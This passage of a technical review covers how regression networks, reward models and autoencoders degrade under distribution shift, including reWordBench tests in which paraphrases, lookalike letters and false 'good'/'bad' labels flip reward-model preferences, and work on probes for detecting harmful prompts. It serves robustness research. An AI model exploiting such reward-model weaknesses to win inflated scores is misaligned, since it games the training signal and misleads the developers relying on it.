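*Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Tan, 2025) compared 12 graph networks on 1,375 shifted tasks built from six data sets of solid materials. No network was best on every task, and some older designs remained competitive with newer ones. A training method that also estimates uncertainty reduced prediction error by an average of 70.6 per cent on difficult shifted tasks. This figure compares training methods and does not measure how much the shift itself raised the error.

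### Weather

An older benchmark, *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021), reports results in physical units with and without distribution shift. It uses records from Yandex's weather service to predict air temperature from 123 features from weather stations and forecasting models. The training data cover tropical, dry and mild climates from September 2018 to early April 2019. The shifted test data cover snowy and polar climates from mid-May to early July 2019.

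The RMSE was 1.60 °C on new data from the familiar climates and dates and 2.60 °C on the shifted data, so the MSE was 2.6 times as large. The combined RMSE of 2.16 °C does not show this difference. Averaging the predictions of ten models reduced the RMSE to 2.37 °C on the shifted data and 1.52 °C on the unshifted data.

These models are boosted decision trees, so the figures are only indirect evidence about networks. Climate and season changed together, so the test cannot separate their effects. If snowy and polar temperatures are harder for any model to predict, some of the increase would remain after training on data from those climates.

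Malinin and colleagues argue that no model can be robust to every shift, so a model should at least give a high estimate of uncertainty when it is likely to be wrong. To test whether a model does this, they replace its predictions with the true values, starting with the least certain, and record how the error falls. If the uncertainty estimates are good, the largest errors disappear first.

### Interval coverage

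A regression network can express uncertainty as a prediction interval, a range that should contain the target with a stated probability. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain their targets. Suppose a network predicts the cooling unit's power draw, and 90 per cent of its errors on validation data (examples kept out of training) are no larger than 1 kW. An engineer can then turn a prediction of 12 kW into a 90 per cent interval from 11 to 13 kW. If 90 of the next 100 targets fall inside their intervals, coverage is 90 per cent, which matches the stated probability.

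Now suppose the temperature sensor starts to read 2.5 °C too high, which raises every prediction by 1 kW. The intervals are as wide as before, but the average target is now at the edge of its interval. If the original errors followed a normal distribution centred on zero, coverage falls to 50 per cent.

In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) measured coverage on eight tasks that predict a number from an image. They trained standard ResNet34 networks and compared five ways of producing 90 per cent intervals. The simplest, conformal prediction, adds a fixed amount to the prediction and subtracts the same amount from it, as in the cooling unit example. The other four produce intervals whose width varies from image to image. One uses a single network that outputs the ends of the interval, another uses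 a single network that outputs a mean and a variance, and the remaining two combine the predictions of five networks.

The researchers then calibrated every method on validation data that resembled the training data. They scored each validation image by how far the target lay outside its interval, with a negative score if it lay inside. For an interval from 11 to 13, a target of 13.5 scores 0.5 and a target of 12.2 scores −0.8. They then moved both ends of every interval outwards by the 90th percentile of these scores, or inwards if it was negative, which brought coverage on the validation data to 90 per cent.

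The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest test coverage among the five methods.

| Task | How the test data differ from the training data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cells in a synthetic image | Counts of 1–200 instead of 51–150 | 50–59% |
| Angle of a synthetic chair | Includes angles of 30–60°, absent from training | 66–75% |
| Wealth of an area, from satellite images | Different African countries | 82–87% |
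| Volume of a heart chamber, from ultrasound | Heart about to contract instead of fully contracted | 60–80% |
| Size of a brain tumour in an MRI image | Different scans, chosen at random | 87–89% |
| Size of a skin lesion | Images from Australia instead of Austria | 71–82% |
| Area of cell nuclei in a tissue sample | Samples from a different source, with different staining | 55–84% |
| Area of buildings in an aerial photograph | Rural Austria instead of Austin and Chicago | 64–81% |

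No method reached 90 per cent coverage on any of the eight tasks. On unshifted versions of the two synthetic tasks, all five methods covered 90 or 91 per cent. In additional tests with intermediate ranges of cell counts and chair angles, coverage fell with each increase in the shift.

For the heart images, the conformal prediction intervals contained the true value in only 60 per cent of test cases. Because the intervals have a fixed width, 40 per cent of the test errors exceeded a limit that only 10 per cent of the validation errors exceeded. If both sets of errors are normally distributed around zero, the test errors were typically about twice as large as the validation errors.

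Coverage can also be much lower for unfamiliar cases than the overall figure suggests. In the cell-counting task, about half the test counts fall within the training range if the counts are evenly spread. If coverage within that range stayed at 90 per cent, the intervals for the other half contained only 10 to 27 per cent of the targets. In another version, the training data included low and high counts but not those in the middle, and the same calculation gives 38 to 51 per cent coverage for the missing counts. Coverage was therefore higher for unfamiliar values between familiar ones than for values outside the training range. The chair task shows the same pattern.

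Combining five networks gave the best results overall, but not on the images of tissue samples. On those, the ensemble that predicted both means and variances had the lowest validation error of the five methods but also the lowest test coverage, at 55 per cent. Conformal prediction, which uses intervals of fixed width, covered 84 per cent. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain why methods with variable widths did so badly on these images.

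Conformal prediction's mathematical guarantee of coverage holds only if the validation and test examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but a shift usually breaks this condition, as in Tibshirani and colleagues' aircraft wing test.

A model can also decline to predict when an image looks unfamiliar. The best method for this modelled the distribution of the network's internal features on the training images and rejected any image whose features were less likely than those of about 95 per cent of the validation images. In the shifted cell-counting task, which used synthetic images, it rejected 46 per cent of the images and raised one method's coverage from 54 to 89 per cent on the rest. On the heart images, it rejected 29 per cent but raised coverage only from 73 to 75 per cent, so tests on synthetic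 data alone would have made this rejection method look much more reliable than it was.

The wealth task is a smaller version of PovertyMap from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of data sets with realistic shifts. The network predicts an index of household assets that comes from field surveys. These surveys are expensive, so researchers want to train a network on countries that have them and use it in countries that have only satellite images. The benchmark therefore tests networks on countries left out of training. *PGrad* (2023) describes a split of 23 countries into 13 for training, five for choosing a model and five for testing.

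The shift did only moderate damage in Gustafsson and colleagues' version. Conformal prediction set an error threshold that 10 per cent of the validation errors exceeded, and 13 per cent of the test errors exceeded it.

*PGrad* scores PovertyMap by the correlation between predicted and actual wealth, which does not change if a network overestimates every area's wealth by the same amount. A network that overestimated every area by exactly 0.5 would have a perfect correlation but an MSE of 0.25. An aid agency that only wants to rank areas might accept this error, but one that gives money to every area below a fixed wealth level would miss some areas that qualify.

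### Image reconstruction

MRI scanners and some cameras can save time by recording fewer measurements than the image has pixels. A network can then estimate the full image, which makes it a regression network with thousands of outputs. Its squared error is the sum or average of the squared differences between the estimated and true pixel values.

Many different images can fit the same measurements, so the network has to rely on patterns in its training images. For example, a scanner might record only the sum of an image's two pixels. If the two pixels were always equal in training, the network learns to split the sum in half. For a new image with values 8 and 2, the scanner records 10 and the network outputs 5 and 5, a total squared error of 18. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the recorded sum would add only 0.005 to the expected squared error, so a noise test would not reveal the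 much larger error on the new image.

The scanner works as before but the mix of images has changed, so this is a prior probability shift. The measurement 10 looks ordinary, so a method that rejects unfamiliar inputs would accept it.

A perturbation found by searching for a harmful one can damage a network's output far more than random noise of the same size, so studies can reach different results on noise without contradicting each other. *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that some studies found trained reconstruction networks remarkably resilient to noise, while others found that tiny perturbations could cause severe artefacts.

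In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) compared trained networks with untrained ones. An untrained network has no training set and adjusts its weights to fit each new measurement, but both kinds lost accuracy to a similar degree when the images differed from those used to develop the methods.

This comparison makes it harder to attribute the drop in performance to training alone, since an untrained network's weights can't be specialised to the old images. The new images may have been harder to reconstruct, or the researchers may have tuned both methods' settings to the old ones. Without such a comparison, an increase in error after a shift is weak evidence of what caused it.

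### Reward models

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answer to a prompt. Developers use the scores to compare answers or to train the language model to give better ones. Some reward models learn by minimising the squared difference between their output and a human rating, as other regression networks do. Others learn from pairs of answers with one marked as better, but many of these also output a number for each answer.

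Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for text. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with an identification number. Adding 0.1 to a token's number does not give another token, and the next whole number may belong to an unrelated word. An engineer could add noise to the continuous values the network calculates from each token, but the result would usually not match any text.

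Researchers test reward models by rewriting the input text, for example by paraphrasing it or adding typing errors. They can vary the share of words they change, but this is a poor measure of the change's strength, because deleting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace almost every word and preserve it. These tests therefore usually compare scores before and after each kind of change and do not produce a robustness curve.

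In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 such changes to RewardBench, a standard test in which the reward model should give the better of two answers the higher score. They tested ten leading reward models, of which seven output a number and three are language models that name the better answer. The table gives the accuracy of three of the models that output a number, before and after each change. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

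| Change | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | InternLM2-20B-Reward | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase prompt and answers | 91 → 75% | 88 → 80% | 83 → 68% |
| Delete a letter from 30% of words | 91 → 88% | 88 → 82% | 83 → 72% |
| Replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets | 90 → 59% | 88 → 53% | 83 → 63% |
| Swap the formats of right and wrong maths answers | 95 → 73% | 94 → 95% | 91 → 71% |
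| Label good code "bad" and bad code "good" | 93 → 22% | 96 → 56% | 80 → 39% |

Human readers can barely tell the lookalike letters from the originals, but the tokenizer turns them into different tokens. The maths result has a simpler explanation. In RewardBench, every correct maths answer appears in a box and every wrong one under a heading. Swapping the formats lowered the scores of correct answers and raised those of wrong ones, so some models had apparently learned to reward the box.

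The last row of the table is the least relevant to ordinary use, since few programmers label working code "bad". The paraphrases are more realistic, but another language model wrote them and may sometimes have changed the meaning. Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand, so some of the lost accuracy may come from faulty paraphrases. A few changes raised accuracy; for example, one reward model improved from 75 to 80 per cent when words had missing letters.

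The scores can also change a lot without affecting accuracy. If a rewrite lowers the scores of both answers by the same amount, their order stays the same, so accuracy does not fall. Wu and colleagues found changes that had little effect on accuracy but changed the scores a lot, which could make training on those scores unstable.

Errors in the scores also do not average out when developers select the highest-scoring of many answers, because this favours answers whose scores are too high. If a language model writes 64 equally good answers and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score is too high by about 2.3 standard deviations of the error on average.

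To reduce sensitivity to wording, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model with an extra penalty. If s is the human rating, r the score for the original answer and r′ the score for its paraphrase, the training minimises the average of

(r − s)² + α(r − r′)²

The first term is ordinary squared error. The second penalises prediction volatility, and the researchers set its weight α to 10. Bishop showed that training with small noise penalises the network's slope. The second term is similar, but it penalises changes in the prediction when the wording changes.

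On ordinary conversations, a normally trained model's accuracy fell from 93.6 to 78.3 per cent across all the changes, while the model with the penalty fell from 90.5 to 82.6 per cent. Most of the improvement came from changes other than paraphrasing, although the extra training used only paraphrases. But the model with the penalty was less accurate on unchanged text in all four categories of RewardBench. On safety questions, its accuracy fell by less but was still lower on changed text, at 73.1 per cent against 75.3, so a smaller drop in accuracy is not enough to show that a model is better.

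The penalty seemed to help. When each reward model selected the best of 64 answers, the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged the new model's selections better in up to 59 per cent of comparisons. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had also written the training paraphrases, so a test with human judges would be more convincing.

Later work has extended these tests. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies reWordBench to newly trained reward models of several sizes. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a reward model's gradients to search for rewrites that reverse a correct preference. Its reversal rates measure vulnerability to this search, so they are not comparable with the effect of an ordinary paraphrase.

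*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) separately measures volatility and error in reward models that score how much progress a recorded attempt has made towards a goal. Each model scores the same attempt several times, with the goal worded differently each time. The measure of volatility, called the score crossing rate, is the share of attempts that get a failing score with one wording and a successful score with another. The measure of error compares the average score with a human's. If an attempt deserves 50 out of 100 but gets 10 with one wording and 90 with another, the average is exactly right even though the two scores contradict each other. Adding wordings can raise the crossing rate but never lower it, so the rate is comparable between models only if they are tested with the same set of wordings.

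### Which findings recur across fields?

In several unrelated fields, baseline error did not reliably predict performance after a shift. Graph models predicted density best for ordinary molecules but not for extreme ones, and the ensemble with the lowest validation error on tissue samples had the worst coverage. Among the seven reward models that output numbers, the one that was most accurate on the original text was no longer the most accurate after 18 of the 28 changes.

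In tests on molecules, cell counts and chair angles, networks also predicted poorly outside the range of their training targets. These tests used different kinds of network and input, so the weakness is unlikely to come from one design.

Other results each come from a single benchmark and need repeating elsewhere. These include findings that pretraining did not help with extreme molecules, that uncertainty-aware training helped greatly with materials, and that training a reward model on paraphrases had wider benefits. The evidence that fixed-width intervals work better on tissue samples is weaker still, because the advantage did not recur on the other real images in the same benchmark.

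The increase in error found in one field can't be used to predict the increase in another. The MSE rose to 2.6 times the baseline for temperature and to about nine times for the best molecular model, but the two benchmarks hold out different kinds of data and don't measure shift on a common scale. An engineer therefore can't use either figure to estimate how much error a heat wave would add to the cooling unit's predictions.

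## How do shift and noise affect autoencoders?

A regression network has one target for each input, but an autoencoder given a noisy input has two possible targets, the clean input and the noisy one. The right choice depends on the autoencoder's purpose. If a controller uses the output in place of the sensor signal, the output should be close to the clean input. If an operator uses the reconstruction error to detect faults, the output must be compared with the noisy input, because the clean one was not recorded.

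### One network, two scores

Suppose a machine has 100 sensors, and ten independent causes, such as load and outdoor temperature, determine all their readings. Once the averages are subtracted, the readings lie in a ten-dimensional space. A linear autoencoder with a code of ten numbers can reproduce such data exactly. It projects each input onto that space, keeping the part that lies within it and removing the rest.

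Now add independent noise with a standard deviation of σ to every sensor. If P is the projection, x the clean input and ε the noise, the output is P(x + ε) = x + Pε. The expected squared errors, summed over the 100 sensors, are

error against the clean input = E‖Pε‖² = 10σ²

error against the noisy input = E‖ε − Pε‖² = 90σ²

At σ = 0.1, the error is 0.1 against the clean input and 0.9 against the noisy input. The noise has an expected squared length of 1, so the autoencoder has removed 90 per cent of it. The removed noise accounts for the 0.9 error against the noisy input.

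If the code has k numbers instead of ten, with k at least ten, the error against the clean input is kσ² and the error against the noisy input is (100 − k)σ². An autoencoder with a code of 100 numbers can copy its input exactly, so its error against the noisy input is zero at every noise scale, even though it removes no noise. A developer who chose the code size by minimizing that error would pick the least useful network.

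An offset in the sensors has a different effect, which depends on its direction. The table compares it with noise.

| Change to the input | Error against the clean input | Error against the recorded input |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Offset of length 1 inside the ten directions | 1 | 0 |
| Offset of length 1 outside the ten directions | 0 | 1 |

An offset inside the ten directions looks like a change in one of the causes. For example, the sensors might all move as they would if the load had risen. The autoencoder reproduces these false readings perfectly, so the operator sees no change in the error and the alarm misses the fault. The autoencoder removes an offset outside the ten directions, so the output is unharmed. But the alarm still responds, because removing the offset adds its squared length to the error against the recorded input.

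When a fault adds an offset to one sensor's reading, the offset usually lies partly inside the ten directions the autoencoder reproduces and partly outside them. Averaged over the 100 sensors, a tenth of the offset's squared length lies inside. But if one of the ten causes affects only a single sensor, that sensor takes up a whole direction. The other readings can't be used to detect an error in it, so the autoencoder copies any offset on it.

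The cooling unit from the earlier sections is an example of a case in between. Suppose an autoencoder with a one-number code receives the outdoor temperature and the power draw, each measured in standard deviations (5 °C and 2 kW). It has learned the line that joins 20 °C with 10 kW and 25 °C with 12 kW. The air is at 20 °C and the unit draws 10 kW, but a faulty thermometer reads 25 °C. The autoencoder outputs the nearest point on the line, which is 22.5 °C and 11 kW. This halves the temperature error but adds a 1 kW error to a correct power reading. Both outputs differ from the recorded values by half a standard deviation, so the differences do not show which sensor is at fault.

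### Denoising autoencoders

To train a denoising autoencoder, a developer adds fresh noise to each training input and scores the output against the clean original. This requires clean examples, which an industrial plant with permanently noisy sensors may not have.

In the example with 100 sensors, the best linear denoiser also removes everything outside the ten directions, but it shrinks what is left. Suppose the clean data have a variance of 1 along each of the ten directions. If the denoiser multiplies each by m, its expected error along one direction is

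(1 − m)² + m²σ²

The first part of the error is the signal the denoiser loses, and the second is the noise it lets through. Their sum is lowest at m = 1/(1 + σ²), the same shrinkage that reduced the regression weight from 2 to 1.6 in an earlier example. The best m therefore depends on σ, but a linear denoiser has only one m for each direction. The table gives the total error against the clean input for denoisers trained at two noise scales.

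| Noise scale in the test | Trained at σ = 0.1 | Trained at σ = 1 | Best linear denoiser for that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 9.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 39 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

Each denoiser matches the best linear denoiser only at the noise scale it was trained on. The denoiser trained on strong noise halves the signal, so it has an error of 2.5 even on clean inputs. At σ = 2, its error is higher than the 10 that a network would have if it always output the average.

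A nonlinear denoiser can do better if its training covers a range of noise scales. Everything outside the ten directions is noise, so the network could use the other 90 to estimate σ² for each input to within about 15 per cent and adjust the shrinkage. Training does not ensure that it works well above the highest noise scale covered.

Shrinkage also causes errors under covariate shift, as it did for the regression weight. If a heat wave shifts the data by two standard deviations along one direction, the denoiser trained at σ = 1 reproduces only half the shift, which adds 1 to its error against either target. An alarm based on this denoiser can therefore respond to a shift that the plain projection would miss, but it responds equally to real heat waves and to faulty sensors that produce the same readings.

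### Why reconstruction error can miss faults

To build an alarm, an operator sets a threshold on the error against the recorded input. In the 100-sensor example with noise of σ = 0.1, this error averages 0.9, and a threshold of 1.13 sets off the alarm for 5 per cent of normal readings. If the noise rises to σ = 0.12, the alarm sounds for about 80 per cent of readings. An offset of length 1 outside the ten directions sets it off nearly every time, but an offset inside them does not raise the rate above 5 per cent, even if its length is 100.

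Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that every fully trained linear autoencoder has this weakness. Such a network projects its input onto the directions in which the training data vary most, called principal components. The encoder may mix these components in any reversible way, but the decoder undoes the mixing. The network therefore reproduces any combination of the principal components with zero error, however far that point lies from the training data. The cooling unit's autoencoder would reproduce a reading of 120 °C and 50 kW perfectly, because that reading lies on the learned line.

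The argument partly applies to networks of rectified linear units. Beyond the edge of the training data, moving further out may not switch any more units on or off. The network is then linear from there on, and it can reconstruct distant points well if the encoder and decoder still match. Sigmoid units level off for large inputs, so a network made of them has trouble reconstructing distant points.

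Bouman and Heskes looked for these effects in small networks with two inputs and a code of one number. One data set was a single cluster of 100 points, another was two clusters, and a third followed a curve. Networks with rectified linear units reconstructed large areas outside the data almost perfectly, in one case better than much of the area that the data occupied. The sigmoid network did not do this with the single cluster, but with two clusters it had a strip of low error in the empty gap between them.

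The researchers then trained a convolutional autoencoder on MNIST images of the digits 4, 5 and 7, again with a code of only two numbers. They decoded a grid of codes into images, passed each image through the autoencoder, and looked for low errors away from the training data. One such image resembled none of the three digits but had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. These errors must be sums over the 784 pixels, since the average squared error of pixels between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1. An autoencoder trained on the digits 0 and 1 gave an error of 0.022 for a mixture of the two, compared with a minimum of 1.61 for its training images.

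These experiments show that blind spots exist, but not how often a real fault falls into one. The researchers found the images by searching, and any image the decoder produces is more likely than most to be reconstructed well on a second pass. The two-number code also reconstructs ordinary digits poorly, so it is easy to find images with lower error. However, having lower error than every training image is a stricter condition than a real fault has to meet, since a fault goes undetected whenever its error is below the operator's threshold.

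The blind spots appeared only in some runs, depending on the random seed and the choice of digits, and some appeared or disappeared between passes through the training data. One area of low error contained a slanted 1, which the autoencoder correctly accepted. An operator with only normal data cannot tell from the error on that data whether a particular network has a harmful blind spot.

The operator can still look for one by searching the autoencoder's codes, which Bouman and Heskes recommend doing before relying on any autoencoder as an alarm. A grid search works when the code has two numbers, and an optimiser can search longer codes. The operator can also monitor the code. In the linear example, an offset inside the ten directions changes the code by the offset's full length, so monitoring the code reveals a change that the error does not show. But a real heat wave also changes the code,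 and Bouman and Heskes warn that some anomalies have codes close to those of normal data.

### Random pixels that come out as characters

When an input is far from the training data, an autoencoder's output can look familiar even when the error is large. Agarwala, Dees and Lowman (2022), in *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture*, trained autoencoders on MNIST digits with codes of up to 19 numbers, using two random seeds. They gave each autoencoder ten data sets of 70,000 random-pixel images. The data sets' average brightness ranged from 0.13, the same as in MNIST, to 0.87.

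Autoencoders with short codes turned the random pixels into images that looked like digits. The digits varied within a data set and between seeds. Autoencoders with longer codes produced shapes that look handwritten but are not digits, which the researchers call "generalized characters". A single autoencoder of this kind produced similar characters for all the random data sets, but changing the seed or code length changed the character.

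The linear example helps to explain this. Projecting random noise onto ten directions out of 784 keeps only about 1.3 per cent of its squared length. The output always lies in the space of familiar images, so a person who looked only at the output might mistake it for a successful reconstruction. The reconstruction error would reveal the failure here, because it was small only for the MNIST images.

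To see how the autoencoders respond to small changes in their inputs, Agarwala and colleagues also calculated the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, the factors by which the network scales a change along certain directions. The projection in the 100-sensor example has ten eigenvalues of 1, for the directions it keeps, and 90 of 0, for those it removes. The autoencoders trained on digits came fairly close to this pattern, though the eigenvalues for the directions they preserved averaged slightly below 1. On random pixels, this average varied a great deal between code lengths, and the eigenvalues within each network were more spread out.

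At longer codes, the network also locally reversed the orientation of its input, as a mirror does, for about half the random images in all but the darkest data sets. It did so for very few digits. The researchers conclude that the network had learned nothing about orientation for inputs so far from its training data.

The eigenvalues also suggest that the random images had different codes from the digits, even where the outputs looked like digits. If two codes are close together, the network should respond similarly near them, but its responses near the random images and the digits often differed. An alarm based on the code or on the Jacobian might therefore detect unusual inputs even when their outputs look normal, but Agarwala and colleagues did not build and test one. They also trained without the usual methods for smoothing an autoencoder's response, and networks trained with those methods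 might be more stable.

### Why blurred images look more normal than clean ones

In both the linear example and the random pixels, the damage adds something to the input. Damage that removes detail can lower the error instead. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* using CIFAR-10-C, a version of the small CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. They trained several models on clean images only and measured how well each model's score separated corrupted images from clean ones.

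One of the models was a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder gives a range of likely codes for each image instead of a single code. Its training adds a penalty, the KL divergence, that keeps these codes close to a standard bell-shaped distribution. To score an image, the researchers combined this penalty with a measure of how well the output matches the image's local brightness, contrast and pattern. They chose this combination because it gave the best detection results, so the choice favours the VAE. (A supplementary table gives the same results under a different score, probably through a labelling mistake.)

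The table reports detection as AUROC, the AUC used earlier, here on a scale from 0 to 100. It compares pairs of one corrupted and one clean image, and 50 is no better than guessing. Each entry runs from the weakest level of corruption to the strongest.

| Model and score | Gaussian noise | Gaussian blur | Reduced contrast | Average over all 19 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 64.2 → 97.9 | 43.0 → 10.2 | 23.8 → 0.0 | 48.9 |
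| Diffusion model, light added noise | 75.6 → 99.6 | 48.7 → 95.1 | 48.2 → 45.0 | 67.5 |
| Diffusion model, heavier added noise | 53.7 → 73.5 | 50.7 → 98.8 | 50.1 → 50.2 | 63.1 |
| CovariateFlow, likelihood | 100 → 100 | 42.1 → 4.4 | 31.2 → 0.5 | 58.3 |
| CovariateFlow, distance from normal | 99.5 → 99.8 | 50.1 → 89.4 | 55.3 → 95.9 | 74.9 |

The VAE detected noise better as the noise grew stronger, but its results for blur and contrast fell far below 50. The clean image had the more abnormal score in about 90 per cent of pairs at the strongest blur, and in almost every pair at the lowest contrast.

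Viviers and colleagues explain this by saying that a VAE learns to reproduce the broad shapes in an image, which vary slowly from pixel to pixel, but loses much of the fine detail. The lost detail counts as error even for a clean image. Noise raises the error by adding more fine detail that the VAE cannot reproduce, while blur lowers it by removing fine detail.

Suppose the clean data in the 100-sensor example also vary slightly in the other 90 directions, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each. The autoencoder removes this fine detail, so the error on a clean input averages 0.9. Noise of σ = 0.1 doubles the error to 1.8. A blur that halves the detail reduces it to 0.225. The error against the sharp original would still be 0.9, but an operator who has only the blurred input cannot calculate that. Halving the contrast has a similar effect, since it halves the deviations in every direction,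 including these 90. It probably also moves the VAE's codes closer to the centre of their distribution, which lowers the penalty.

The VAE's score responded strongly to corruption, but in opposite directions for different kinds, so averaging hides the response. Averaged over all 19 corruptions, its AUROC stayed between 47.8 and 50.3 at every level. On larger photographs from ImageNet, the average was below 50 at every level.

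Flagging errors that are unusual in either direction is better than flagging only unusually low ones, which would raise the AUROC for blur from 10 to 90 but lower it for noise from 98 to 2. The researchers did something similar with their own model, CovariateFlow. It is a normalising flow, a network that transforms its input reversibly and so can calculate how probable the input is. Probability alone had the same fault as the VAE's score, so they combined it with the steepness of the log-probability at the input. They measured how many standard deviations each score was from its average on normal images, ignored the sign, and added the two distances. This detected strong corruption of all three kinds in the table, but did no better than guessing on the weakest blur.

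The diffusion models in the table are a modern relative of the denoising autoencoder and learn to remove noise at many scales. To test an image, the researchers added noise to it, let the model remove the noise, and compared the result with the original. With light added noise (20 of a possible 1,000 steps), the method detected Gaussian noise well. With heavier noise (150 steps), it detected Gaussian noise much less well but could detect milder blur. Heavier noise probably helps with blur because it hides more of the image, so the model has to fill in detail from what it has learned and produces a sharper image than the blurred original. The two versions also used different similarity measures, so the amount of noise may not explain the whole difference. Neither version detected reduced contrast.

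### Guarantees over a set of inputs

The tests so far sample a limited number of inputs, whereas verification calculates limits that the output stays within for every input in a chosen set. *Safety and Robustness Verification of Autoencoder-Based Regression Models using the NNV Tool* (Pal and Johnson, 2022) applies verification to an autoencoder that cleans up a sensor signal before it reaches a controller. Each signal is a sequence of 100 readings. The fault the paper considers is a spike, which is a brief, large error in one reading that a voltage surge in the sensor can cause.

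The calculation starts with a normal signal and an allowed range for the spike, which define a set of signals that differ at only one point in time. The software passes the whole set through the network one layer at a time. Where a nonlinear layer acts differently on different parts of the set, the software splits the set and follows each part. It then gives the highest and lowest values the output can take at each of the 100 points. The engineer checks whether these limits stay within a tolerance around the normal signal, which is the right target because the controller acts on the output.

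In the worked example, the limits stayed within a tolerance of ±0.0389 at all 100 points and within a tighter tolerance of ±0.0233 at 95. At the worst point, the lower limit was about 0.036 below the normal signal, or 1.55 times the tighter tolerance. Pal and Johnson say this distance is measured from the edge of the tolerance, but it fits their other results only if it is measured from the signal itself. Whether the autoencoder passes therefore depends on how much error the controller can accept.

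A guarantee of this kind limits the largest error, while a noise sweep measures the average. In the 100-sensor example, noise of σ = 0.1 gives an average error of 0.1 against the clean input. Suppose instead that each sensor may be wrong by up to 0.3, which is three standard deviations. The squared length of the total disturbance can then reach 100 × 0.3² = 9. If the sensors all rise equally with the load, a shared offset of 0.3 lies within the ten directions the autoencoder keeps, so all of it passes through. The largest error is then 9, or 90 times the average under noise. A noise sweep would almost never produce such an offset, but the guarantee covers it.

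Gaussian noise has no upper limit, however, so no bounded set contains all of it. The chance that all 100 sensors stay within three standard deviations is only 76 per cent. Widening the range to four standard deviations raises this to 99.4 per cent but loosens the guarantee, because the largest possible error rises from 9 to 16.

Pal and Johnson's set was much smaller than this because it allowed an error in only one of the 100 readings, so their result does not cover noise in every reading or a constant offset. It applies to only one normal signal, so a signal from different operating conditions would need a new calculation. They describe the paper as work in progress. It shows that the method works on an autoencoder, but not how many of the 363 test signals would pass.

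### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers also train autoencoders to reproduce the activations of language models, which are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token. A sparse autoencoder's code is longer than its input, with up to about a million entries in the examples below, but only a few entries can be active at once. Researchers hope that each entry, called a latent, stands for one concept that a person can recognise.

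If the prompts shift to a new kind of text, the language model's activations may differ from those the sparse autoencoder was trained on. Low reconstruction error would not show that the latents still mean the same thing, so researchers test them on a task. A common one is probing, in which a simple classifier predicts a fact about the prompt from the activations. If the latents capture concepts, a probe that uses them should depend less on accidental patterns in its training data than one that uses the raw activations.

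Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 data sets, mostly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each data set, they trained a logistic regression on the latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and compared it with probes trained directly on the activations. On ordinary test data, the latent-based probes beat the best alternative for only 2.2 per cent of the data sets. The latent-based probes also gave no consistent advantage when training data were scarce, when one class was rare, or when some training labels were wrong.

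Eight data sets had a shifted version. For three, the researchers changed the language of the prompts, and for another three they altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The last two used existing, harder versions of grammar and logic tests. The researchers trained the probes on ordinary prompts and tested them on 300 shifted ones. Logistic regression on the plain activations generally performed better on the shifted prompts than the probe that used latents.

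The researchers considered two explanations. The first was that the probes relied on irrelevant latents that happened to match the answer in the training data. To test this, they took the eight most important latents for a task and had another language model rank them by relevance. On two tasks, keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on shifted prompts by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the loss caused by the shift, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem.

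The second explanation was that even the relevant latents stop working under shift. A single latent could tell almost perfectly whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room", with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. They then translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active for English and inactive for French. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the English text but too broad, because the latent responded to an English phrase rather than to the idea of a living room.

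Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result on a task closer to practical use: detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, simple classifiers that are trained directly on the activations and need little compute to run. Partly because of this, the team reported in 2025 that it was giving basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority for the time being.

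Both results only compare two methods, so they do not show that linear probes are robust. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes on a language model's activations also do poorly when prompts become much longer or turn into conversations of several exchanges. Kantamneni and colleagues' test of shift also used only eight data sets and one sparse autoencoder. In all their main tests, the probes used only the activations at the last token of the prompt. When both the probes on latents and the baselines could combine information from every token, the share of data sets on which the probes on latents did better rose to 8.7 per cent.

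Better reconstruction does not seem to help much either. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight sparse autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that although newer designs have reduced reconstruction error, it may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks that matter.

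*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) offers a different explanation for the failures. A language model may represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions for different concepts then have to overlap. For example, if concept A at a strength of 1 adds 0.5 to the reading for concept B, an encoder can ignore this by setting a threshold of 0.5 for B, but it then misses a real B with a strength of 0.4. With more concepts than dimensions, no fixed linear calculation can remove every overlap.

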